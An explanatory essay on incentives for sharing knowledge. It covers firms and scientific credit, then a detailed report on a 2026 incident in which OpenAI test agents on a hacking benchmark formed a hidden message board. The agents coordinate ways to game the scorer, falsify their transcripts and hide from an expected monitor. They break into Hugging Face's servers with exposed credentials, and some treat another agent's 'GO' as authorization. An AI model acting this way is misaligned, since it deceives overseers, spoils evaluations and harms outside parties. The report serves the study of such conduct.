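A conversation that goes well therefore tends to be the last one. Poor ideas can spread widely because sharing them gives little away, while the best ideas stay with the few firms that developed them. Something similar may happen in finance, where mutual-fund managers in the same city make similar trades even though they compete on performance. But they may also read the same local news, so this is weak evidence that they talk. The model does more to explain why selfish competitors could form small circles than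 to show that real circles formed this way.

### Publishing part of a result

Scientists also trade knowledge privately. Von Hippel cites a study of laboratories working on one type of laser, nearly all of which preferred to give information only to those that could give something in return. Publication is harder to explain as trade, because it helps every competitor, including those that will never return anything. Scientists who publish get credit instead, which under the priority rule goes to whoever publishes a result first.

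In *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, Boyer (2013) asks whether a scientist who has completed one step of a project should publish it or keep it until the next step is done. In 1958 Schawlow and Townes published the principle of the laser before anybody had built one. They got the credit and a patent, and a rival who applied for a similar patent a few months later got nothing. But their paper started a race among American laboratories, and another scientist, Maiman, built the first working laser in 1960.

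In Boyer's model, two equally able scientists work through the same steps in the same order. Suppose there are two equally hard steps, each worth 10 points of credit, and one scientist has just completed the first. If she publishes, she gets 10 points and has an even chance of winning the other 10, so she expects 15 in total. If she waits, she has an even chance of finishing the second step before her rival finishes the first, which would earn her all 20 points. Otherwise the rival publishes the first step, and she has an even chance at the second. Waiting is therefore worth 12.5 points on average, so she should publish.

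Boyer proves that when all the steps are equally hard and equally rewarding, publishing each one immediately beats saving everything for the end, however many steps there are. With two unequal steps, a scientist should hold back the first if the second is worth more than about twice as much, or is more than about twice as easy. The exact factor is (2 − p)/(1 − p), where p is the chance of completing the first step in one period, and it is close to 2 when research is slow. In the example, if the second step were worth 40 points, publishing the first immediately would bring 30 on average and waiting would bring 35.

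Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, extends the result to any number of scientists, who may work at different speeds, and to steps of different difficulty. The main condition, which Heesen calls Proportional Credit, is that

c₁λ₁ ≥ c₂λ₂

for every scientist and every pair of steps, where step 1 comes before step 2. Here c is the credit for a step and λ is the scientist's speed at it, so that 1/λ is the expected time it takes. The product cλ is then the credit earned per unit of expected work, and it must not rise as the project goes on. If the condition holds, every scientist who wants the most credit should publish every step at once, as long as the others do. Heesen also proves that no other pattern of behaviour is stable.

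In one of Heesen's examples, a scientist works three times as fast as her competitor, and they compete for 16 points on each of two steps. If both publish at once, she can expect 24 points and he can expect eight. If she alone holds back, she can expect only 23.25. She could expect 27 if both kept their results secret, but he would gain by publishing, so the secrecy would not last. In another example, the scientists are equally fast, but the second step takes a third as long as the first. Whoever finishes the first step has a three in four chance of finishing the second before the other catches up. Both therefore hide their results, and each can expect 16 points, the same as if both had published.

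### Whether scientists need an enforced rule

Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, starts from a race in which only the first team to make a discovery gets the credit. This priority rule gives each team a strong reason to keep its data and methods secret before the discovery. Yet all the teams may be better off if everyone shares, so Strevens argues that they would be willing to sign a contract that makes sharing compulsory. The sociologist Robert Merton had described a norm of sharing in science and called it communism, meaning that findings belong to the community.

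To see what the contract would add, suppose two laboratories are racing to make a discovery worth 100 points to whichever is first. Each has a 30% chance of making it alone, or a 50% chance with the other's knowledge. If both would eventually succeed, each is equally likely to be first. Each can expect 25.5 points if neither shares and 37.5 if both do. But if only one shares, it can expect 22.5 and the other 42.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without an enforced rule neither shares and each can expect only 25.5.

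Heesen's scientists don't face this problem because they get credit for each step and are certain to finish the project eventually, so sharing doesn't change the total credit available. Heesen agrees that Strevens's model is more realistic in allowing for failure, and leaves open what happens when a project can fail and each step also earns credit. In the example above, if sharing earned a laboratory more than five extra points, neither would gain by holding back, and they would not need a contract.

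The disagreement is therefore largely about how often scientists get enough credit for partial results. Heesen thinks they often do, but accepts that rewards tend to follow a result's social value more than its difficulty, and that whoever finishes a project may get a large share of the reward. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) independently arrived at essentially the same game, and *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, their paper, cites evidence that existing rewards discourage scientists from sharing partial progress. That evidence counts against Heesen's model as a description of science today, but not against the advice that follows from it, to give more credit for early steps.

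Strevens also objects that credit gives scientists no reason to share raw data or details of method that are too minor to publish. Heesen replies that scientists share such material much less often, so there may be no general habit to explain. This lower rate of sharing suggests that credit matters and that the norm of sharing is too weak to replace it on its own.

Heesen proposes looking at who complains when a scientist keeps a result secret. If sharing is a contract, direct competitors should complain, because the scientist has cheated them. If credit drives sharing, secrecy benefits those competitors, and the complaints should come from scientists on nearby projects who wanted to use the result. Scientists on nearby projects would have reason to complain under a contract too, so the test depends on whether direct competitors complain.

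In a review of *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, Kasirzadeh points out that Strevens treats exchanging information as free, and that companies that fund research may forbid it. A strong laboratory may also refuse to sign a contract to share. Suppose it has a 60% chance of making the discovery and its rival has a 10% chance, and that full exchange would raise these to 65% and 60%. The strong laboratory's chance of winning the prize would fall from 57% to about 46%. The steel companies avoided such bargains by trading valuable know-how only with companies that could offer valuable know-how in return.

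### What these cases add

For people and firms, the cases add several conditions to those for repeated exchange:

- Using the knowledge has to be worth more to each side than being the only one to have it. That balance can change within one contract competition, so a firm that refuses today may help again after the award.
- The giver has to be able to tell whether the partner knows anything worth having in return.
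- If the hoped-for return is an improved version of the same idea, the partner must be unable to make the improvement without hearing the idea, and the two must not compete for too many of the same customers.
- If the return is credit, early steps have to earn enough of it, and claiming it has to involve revealing the result. In 1610 Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which secured priority without giving rivals the discovery.
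- If none of these returns is large enough, the parties need an enforced rule and some way to notice that a member is holding back. That is difficult when nobody else knows that the knowledge exists.
- When employees do the sharing, their interests have to fit their employer's. Von Hippel suggests that an engineer may help competitors partly in the hope of a job with one of them. Even then the engineer has a reason to protect vital secrets, because few companies want to hire somebody who betrayed the last one.

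## What OpenAI's test agents gained by pooling knowledge in July 2026

The steel engineers could choose their partners and expected to deal with them for years. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another in the middle of a test, with at most a few days left to run. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them had little to lose by helping, and one agent passing the test didn't stop another from passing, so even a purely selfish agent would have had reason to share, at least at first.

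### Tasks without solutions, and the boards before July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own closed-off virtual computer. Some had large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

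The benchmark's developers estimate that the flaws in 30–40% of the target programs can't be used to get the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This is probably partly because an agent with a solvable task could solve it and finish, while a stuck agent kept looking around. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when it allowed them more reasoning.

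A stuck agent had hardly any other use for its steps, so c, what it gave up by replying, was close to zero. The threshold c/b, which the chance of another exchange has to reach, was then also close to zero, and even a small chance of a useful answer would justify a post.

The agents could reach one another because their virtual computers all used the same internal store of software packages, called Artifactory. They had also used it this way in May, during training, when OpenAI gave one agent a task that required a file but forgot to supply it. The agent reasoned that perhaps another agent "could voluntarily upload!" the file, according to an excerpt that OpenAI staff showed at the Black Hat security conference in August and the Bloomberg journalist Maggie Eastland quotes. On 12 May it left a note in the store asking for the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added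 their own.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not realize how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the store on 6 July, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed the next day.

According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI began training the persistent model behind the July agents on 11 June, while the first board was still running. OpenAI later found that agents had in rare cases improvised channels to one another during training, and that the training had reinforced the habit. It thinks the habit grew out of exercises in which agents were supposed to work together. The July board therefore can't show what agents without such training would do when they discovered one another.

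### From one request to a joint project

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that the flaw in its task could not reveal the flag. It had seen traces of other agents in the package store and reasoned that some of them might have the same task or a related one. It posted a single line that named the task, described the obstacle in two words and asked for ideas. That post started what became the main board, although other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier without this agent knowing.

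Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Within the first hour, one agent suggested how the benchmark generated its flags. Knowing the method would let any agent work out its flag without attacking anything. Another agent, which had obtained the real flag from its own program, confirmed that the suggested method gave the same flag. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. A discovery like this makes a pooled search worthwhile, and the agent that made it told the others at once.

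The agents did not think they could use it. Some of them had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag through the intended flaw. They inferred that a model would read their transcripts, the records of everything they had done, and reject any flag that came from somewhere else. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its computed flag, because they expected the scorer to notice. The agents now had to make it look as if they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw, and poisoned agents also had to hide that they had seen it before.

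About ten hours after the first request, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's full notes and promised credit and collaboration. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and posted a compressed file of its findings. The newcomer read that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, so it decided not to repeat the work. Other agents with identical tasks also found each other and formed what they called exact task teams.

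The founder and its successor had the same task but separate scores, so their goals were only parallel. The founder did get something back from the handover. Later that day, it found a technique on the board from a line of work the successor had helped start, and tried it. But the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote covers only the successor's budget and the wish to collaborate, not getting anything back.

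In the first hours, most messages were about proper solutions to particular tasks, although even working on these together was against the rules. By 10 July, most were about general ways of fooling the scorer. The successor considered a wide variety of these, which Wijk and colleagues group into three approaches: replacing the program under attack with an easier one, altering the transcripts, and interfering with the grading. Together, these approaches accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face.

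The change of subject made it easier to cooperate. Help with one task is useful only to an agent with that task or a similar one, so two agents picked at random would usually have had little to exchange. A general method would be useful to all of them, and an agent working on such a method didn't need to find a partner that knew what it lacked.

The attack grew out of the same search, because agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make the company's servers disclose files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and within hours hundreds of agents had dropped other work to use it. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the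 board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them joined it. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests a week later.

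### How much the investigators could see

Most of this account comes from two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the basic counts are probably sound.

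Wijk and colleagues' account of how well the agents worked together is less reliable. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although some of the agents they were investigating were instances of the same model. The model made errors that they took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. The agents had also faked some entries in at least 96 transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

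OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. It had also locked away the persistent model after the incident, so the investigators could not question it or run it again. That makes it much harder to learn why the agents shared, because the best test would be to repeat the situation with one incentive changed, for example by telling the agents that nobody would ever reply, and see whether they still posted.

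### Messages, files and duplicated work

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by type, mostly using their opening words. This table excludes files, and each share is a fraction of the messages in the table.

| Type of message | Number, 7–13 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as plans and claims to a job | 3,810 | 5% |
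| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

There were almost two messages of the first type for every question, which suggests that agents seldom left questions unanswered. We can't tell from the table how many questions got a useful answer, because the first type also includes thanks, greetings and status updates. At least a third of all messages were replies marked as going to or coming from a particular agent.

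The agents also posted 5,161 files in the same period. Each board entry could hold only a short text, so they split each file into pieces, about 190 on average, and wrote scripts to send and reassemble them. Sharing a tool this way took more work than answering a question, and that extra work may have decided which discoveries spread. At least three agents seem to have found a way of falsifying their transcripts before the one whose method caught on. Two of these agents survived their own first attempt, but neither seems to have posted a usable package with instructions, as the later agent did. Wijk and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, though they also allow that their reconstructed times may be wrong.

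Some agents seem to have begun storing copies of their notes on the board to guard against memory loss. Occasionally an agent's virtual computer crashed and restarted, which set its memory back to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it could not remember sending. OpenAI says the improvised channels in training started in a similar way, when an agent left a note, often as a memory aid, and others found it. Letting others read a note takes no extra work for an agent that wrote it for itself, so some of what looks like sharing for others' benefit may be a side effect of keeping notes.

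Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, as several examples on the board show. Agents founded two boards within five hours of each other. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a separate folder for messages addressed to it, because the main list had grown too long to read easily. Nobody used it, but five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and others copied it. By 13 July agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work.

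It sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate were about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. They also estimate that the agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators took over and agents specialized in separate "lanes". At least one of the successor's assignments asked for both positive and negative results. Some reports of failure did reach other agents. For example, the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines had noted beforehand that another agent had searched one dataset for earlier attempts at its task and found none.

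### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Agents built altered versions of many target programs that could be solved through the required flaw. They learned a little about how the scorer ran, developed working tools for falsifying new entries in their transcripts and gained administrator access to the package store. Some of the experiments behind these results ended the run of the agent that carried them out, so only other agents could use what it had found.

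None of this achieved the agents' goals. They never got an altered program to load in place of the original, and they found no way to remove old entries from a transcript. By 13 July they had no general method of getting past the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues did not test how far a single agent could have got, and say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

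Most of the work was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag that the group had learned to compute on the first night, whether or not it was poisoned. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". The group had gained nearly everything it could within four hours, and it spent the remaining days on a problem that did not exist. It is less clear how many agents used the early gain, because Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine what agents submitted at the end of their runs.

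The agents believed they lacked a general method, so they had good reason to look for one together, even though the work turned out to be needless. That needless work shows a limit to pooling, which another of the group's projects helps to explain.

On 9 July an agent reported that its virtual computer had crashed and restarted, and asked whether others had seen the same. Many agents wanted to understand the restarts, hoping to use them to load the altered programs. An early theory was that the computers were short of memory, but agents with plenty of memory then reported restarts too. Another agent said the restarts came at regular intervals and predicted the next wave, but others soon showed that it was wrong. Later an agent persuaded some of the others to hurry their plans because of a wave that never came. One agent eventually set up automatic reports that seem to have settled a minor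 point about how the restarts worked. The agents made many mistakes, but the bad theories didn't last because each agent had its own observations to compare with the others'.

Their belief about the scorer did last, because they had no such independent evidence. They had all taken it from the same paper, which they had read correctly, but OpenAI's setup was different. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so it never learned whether it had passed and could not tell the others. The founder passed the belief on with its notes, describing the scorer to its successor as strict. Repeating the claim added no evidence for it, but the repetition may well have looked like confirmation.

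### How agents decided what to trust

For most of the five days, nothing on the board proved who had written a message. Agents chose their own names, and any agent could post under any name. Wijk and colleagues found that each name still usually belonged to one agent throughout, so agents could in principle have built up reputations.

The agents could check a discovery by trying it, and they often did. The flag method, the Hugging Face method and the techniques for falsifying transcripts all spread after other agents had reproduced them. The agents also had little reason to lie, since none gained by another's failure. Their advice was sometimes careful, too. When one agent wanted to use a new technique to pass, the technique's inventors warned it to test the technique on something harmless first, because a failure might poison it.

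The agents developed most of their rules for orders, which are harder to check than discoveries. Only its owner could change a shared file. An agent could post a hold to make others wait or a veto to stop a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

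The rules did not always work. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Then another agent, which had no more authority over Hugging Face than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and carried on.

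On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. An agent coordinating others that day responded by signing its messages cryptographically, which lets readers verify that two messages come from the same sender. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. The coordinator wanted signatures mainly for orders to go ahead, hold or stop. A signature showed that an order came from the agent that had first claimed a name, but not that the agent had any right to give it. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

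### Trades and free-riding

Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades. In one, two agents had each placed an altered file in the package store and were trying to keep it there even if they crashed. One asked the other to watch over its file and offered to do the same in return. The other replied that its watch was running. An agent can't guard its own file after it crashes, so the trade gave each agent something it couldn't provide for itself, as swapping reviews did for Sichman's two experts. OpenAI also mentions agents that offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere.

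Reciprocity can exist without explicit trades, since the steel engineers kept no tally of favours. But the engineers turned away callers who had nothing to offer, whereas Wijk and colleagues describe no agent that was refused an answer because it had given none. When one agent asked another for a technique, the second replied that its technique was for different software, but offered to review the first agent's work. Agents also warned newcomers, who had not yet contributed anything, not to look at their computed flags. If agents helped whoever asked, a selfish agent had no reason to contribute in the hope of future favours.

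Such an agent should have taken what it needed and given nothing. But Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, by which they meant an agent working only on its own task while encouraging others to do the generally useful work. Agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks, and a small fraction worked only on those tasks, but most joined whatever project was under way without much thought about what they would get from it.

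The evidence against free-riding is weaker than the evidence for helping. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, which included helping other agents but not free-riding, so they can say only that nobody happened to notice any free-riding. They also give no count of agents that read the board and never posted, which would be the plainest form of free-riding.

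Most of these agents also had little to gain by free-riding. In the earlier example of fifty searchers, an agent did better by dropping out because it could use its steps to try to complete its own task another way. An agent with an impossible task had no such alternative. Searching might add only a fraction of a percentage point to its chance of passing, but doing nothing would add less. Agents with solvable tasks would make a better test, since they could have used the steps they spent on the board to work towards a pass. Few such agents seem to have been present, and Wijk and colleagues do not report on them separately.

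## Agents that risked their own tasks to get information for others

Some agents on the July board ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, and many of these agents would no longer be running when the results came in. This is harder to explain by self-interest than joining the search for a cheat, which could benefit a stuck agent. Wijk and colleagues call these experiments self-risking and think the group's large projects often depended on them.

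### What the experiments were for

In the best-documented experiments, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. But the agent could leave behind a script that would post a message to the board when something read its answer. The agent would never see the message, and a faulty script might make the grading fail.

An agent called 49903 proposed this on 9 July, and several agents that had almost used up their budgets tried it straight away. Some set off their own scripts by accident and apologized to the board for the false alarms. A few got real reports through, but these showed only that something had read the answer. One agent reasoned that the information would be "not useful to us, but shared pool", and set up its script anyway.

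Other agents shut down the program they were supposed to attack, hoping that the system would replace it with an altered copy the group had prepared. If it didn't, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail. Agents also risked ending their runs by trying to force their virtual computers to restart and by testing early ways of falsifying their transcripts. On the evening of 9 July, an agent told others to stop one such test because the volunteers had all gone quiet. Seven agents had stopped running within five minutes, while no more than four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the test was the cause.

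The successor, which had taken over the founder's research, assigned some long-running agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer to run tests. Recruiters also told poisoned agents, those that had already seen their computed flag, that they had nothing to lose. On 10 July several recruits tried to get a report from the scorer, but apparently none succeeded. Early the next day one did, with technical help from about half a dozen others, and its script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This was a small result for so many runs, but later agents used it to target their scripts better.

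Nobody knows how many agents took such risks. Wijk and colleagues found 351 messages that looked like reports from these scripts, but expect most to be false positives.

### Four agents that faced the choice

GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the examples that Wijk and colleagues describe by searching for striking ones. The four below therefore can't show how often agents agreed or refused, but they show different reasons for the agents' decisions.

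Agent 53927 had a small budget left when another agent urged it to try to force a restart, but asked it to back up its work and announce its method first. 53927 promised to report back and never did. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that the loss was permanent and were telling everybody not to repeat the test. 53927's transcript ends right after the experiment, which very probably ended its run. Wijk and colleagues don't quote its reasons. It may have hoped to gain, because it could have used one of the group's altered programs if the restart had brought one up.

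EARLY[big] (OpenAI withheld part of the name) was an unusual recruit because it had a very large budget left. It was poisoned, and the others wanted it to submit at once so that its script could report on the scorer. It considered whether submitting would give up its chance of passing. After another message telling it to go ahead, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found this case late and could not determine what happened next. If EARLY[big] submitted the computed flag and its script did no harm, it would have passed, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its flag.

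KAM1196A promised to shut down its target program, reasoning that it should "obey collective", and then tried to put the test off for two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned and so would lose nothing, while the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away the remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It decided to honour the promise, adding that the result was very valuable to many agents and that its own prospects were already poor. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the test. The recruiter's message, which they had to piece together from two parts, seems to ask for a deliberately wrong answer instead of the computed flag. Neither agent knew that the computed flag would have passed and that KAM1196A therefore had a great deal to lose.

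Agent 49903, which had come up with the reporting scripts, planned a more ambitious one that would also test a new cheat. It was over 90% confident in the evidence that the computed flag was correct, so it expected the new cheat to help in fewer than 5% of cases. It put the risk that the script would spoil its submission at perhaps more than 20%, and deleted the script minutes before submitting. Although 49903 had given the other agents the idea, it came closest to free-riding of any agent in the account, because it had encouraged them to run tests and then ran none itself at the end.

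### How much an agent would have to care

Suppose a test is certain to end the volunteer's run but has a 10% chance of finding a method that raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points for each of 50 peers. The peers can expect 0.1 × 50 × 0.5 = 2.5 extra passes. None of these is the volunteer's own, so a selfish agent gains nothing by volunteering, however many passes the peers gain.

Now suppose the agent gives a peer's pass some fraction v of the value it gives its own. If it would have had a chance p of passing by carrying on, it should volunteer when 2.5v ≥ p, or

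v ≥ p/2.5.

The table gives the smallest sufficient v. The last column shows how much more the agent must care if the test has only a 1% chance of finding the method, in which case the group can expect only 0.25 extra passes.

| Agent's own chance of passing | v needed if the test has a 10% chance | v needed if the test has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
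| 0% | anything above 0 | anything above 0 |

For an agent with a 40% chance of passing its own task, volunteering is rational only if it values a peer's pass at about a sixth of its own or more. For an agent with a 2% chance, less than a hundredth is enough. So recruiters who looked for agents with little budget left needed volunteers to care about their peers only about a twentieth as much. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the incident, Cotra likewise said that a small remaining budget made it more rational for an agent to take on a test.

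The recruiter changed KAM1196A's estimates on both sides of the inequality. It lowered KAM1196A's estimate of p by saying that KAM1196A was poisoned, and raised its estimate of the benefit by saying that the result would save hundreds. A volunteer should be wary of such claims, because the recruiter may benefit from the test and risks nothing.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how evolution can favour self-sacrifice for relatives. An animal that dies to save four relatives, each with a 50% chance of carrying the gene for doing so, leaves on average two copies of the gene instead of one. Similarly, an agent that valued each peer's pass half as much as its own would volunteer for the test above even if it were certain to pass otherwise, because 2.5 × 0.5 is more than 1. The agents in the July cases need not have cared nearly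 that much.

The calculation changes if the volunteer might survive to use the result. Suppose the test has a 10% chance of working, which would leave the agent running with a 50% chance of passing, and otherwise ends its run. Taking the test then gives the agent a 5% chance of passing. A selfish agent should take it if its chance would otherwise be 2%, but not if it would be 40%. Agent 53927's test may have been such a gamble.

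49903's test was less drastic, because it would probably not have spoiled the submission. If 49903 gave itself a 90% chance of passing, a 20% risk of ruin would lower that chance by 18 percentage points. If it expected the test to bring its peers 2.5 extra passes, a v of 0.072 would justify the loss. But 49903 thought there was little left to learn. If it expected only 0.1 extra passes, it would have had to value a peer's pass at 1.8 times its own to justify the test.

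Cotra says in the interview that agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one. Agent 49903's refusal fits this, but a selfish agent would also have refused. A simpler script would have better tested whether 49903 cared about its peers, because leaving one would have been less risky and still given them some information. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether 49903 considered doing so.

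### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) analysed a related choice, the volunteer's dilemma, in which a whole group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice. *Coopshift* (2026) gave language models a three-player version. In one set of payoffs, everybody receives 4 points if anyone volunteers, but each volunteer loses 1.5 and so always ends up with 2.5. A player who holds back gets 4 if somebody else volunteers and nothing if nobody does. A selfish player should volunteer if it expects the others not to, and hold back if it expects one of them to volunteer.

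If the players can't agree on who goes, each can volunteer with some probability. In equilibrium, volunteering and holding back are equally good for each player, which happens when the chance that nobody else volunteers is 1.5/4, or 37.5%. With three players, each volunteers 39% of the time, and nobody volunteers 23% of the time. With 50 players, each volunteers only 2% of the time, and nobody volunteers 37% of the time. So in theory, each member of a larger group is less likely to volunteer, and the group is more likely to have no volunteer at all. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

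Recruiters can solve part of this problem by deciding who volunteers. The group does best when the member with the least to lose volunteers and the others hold back, since a second volunteer makes a sacrifice that adds nothing. Agents on the board sometimes coordinated this way, as when they warned one another not to repeat 53927's test. If the seven agents that stopped within five minutes had all been running the same test, the group lost several runs to learn something that one or two might have shown.

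But a selfish agent has a reason to volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma only because it shares in the benefit. An agent that has already stopped gets no benefit. Its payoff is −1.5 if it volunteers and at least 0 if it holds back, so holding back is better whatever the others do. The dilemma can therefore explain why a selfish agent would risk a restart, but not why it would submit early so that others can read a report on the scorer.

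KAM1196A's promise doesn't supply the missing selfish reason either. A selfish agent near the end of its run has no reason to keep a promise, because breaking it loses no future help. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models easily broke public promises out of self-interest when instructed to maximize their own payout in games that included a volunteer's dilemma. KAM1196A had no such instruction. It did try to delay, but it said fairness was one of the reasons for its eventual decision.

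### Which sacrifices self-interest can explain

Self-interest easily explains 49903's withdrawal, and it can explain 53927's gamble if 53927 hoped to use a successful restart. It can also explain why an agent would shut down a target program, if the agent wasn't poisoned and could solve the replacement. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure the replacements in these tests were solvable. Some may have been dummies that would only have shown whether the swap worked.

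The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, mentions an online argument over whether poisoned agents that thought they were doomed had sacrificed anything. If an agent has no chance of passing, testing and sitting idle are equally good for it, so self-interest gives it no reason to run the test or avoid it. But EARLY[big] wrote only that its prospects were "maybe" near zero. It had a very large budget, and other agents were looking for ways to hide that they had seen their flags, so in its own view it still had some chance. Giving up that chance required some motive besides its own score, though a weak one would have been enough.

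Self-interest is a weaker explanation for KAM1196A, which thought its remaining budget was worth something and still decided to give it up. It also fails to explain the agent that set up a reporting script for the "shared pool". That agent was planning for the case in which its own attempt succeeded, so it risked losing a pass and had nothing to gain. The risk was probably small, but a selfish agent would have left the script out.

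These agents may not have cared about their peers. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that they may have just followed instructions they found on the board. If so, their willingness should depend on how hard a recruiter pressed them, whereas if they cared about the group, it should depend on how much they expected the others to gain. KAM1196A's reasoning includes both considerations. The first reporting scripts are better evidence of concern, because agents set them up after reading only a suggestion, before any recruiter was involved. The post attributes the sacrifices to training that rewarded agents as a group.

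None of these motives had to be strong, because nearly every agent that agreed had a small budget, thought its run was spoiled, or both. An agent that will give up a 2% chance of passing to help its peers may still refuse to give up a 40% chance. Wijk and colleagues describe no confirmed case in which an agent gave up what it believed to be a good chance of passing.

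## Agents that shared answers on a public wiki

Most agents in the July group had tasks they could not solve, so they lost little by spending steps on others. Another group of OpenAI's agents had ordinary questions and only seconds to answer most of them, yet they also helped one another. From 24 May to 22 June 2026, they used a nearly abandoned German wiki to share questions, answers and advice. Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and Larsen discovered this in August and described it in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September. They found about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves.

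### The task and who was running it

Each agent had to look up numbers on public statistics websites, usually in five rounds. It might get almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of 43 and a half minutes, then 65 seconds for the second question. Each later question varied the one before, for example by asking for the same figure for another state, but the agent didn't know in advance what would change. It was supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. The investigators don't know whether the task was part of training or testing.

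Many of the names referred to OpenAI, which proves little because anybody can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually opened a page within minutes of an edit to it, which is better evidence. On 21 June, visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the wiki, and the posts stopped almost completely the next day. The investigators infer that OpenAI was running the agents itself, partly because so many runs would have been expensive for an outside customer.

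OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. It admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI did not comment on the details of the task, the news agency DPA reported in 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*.

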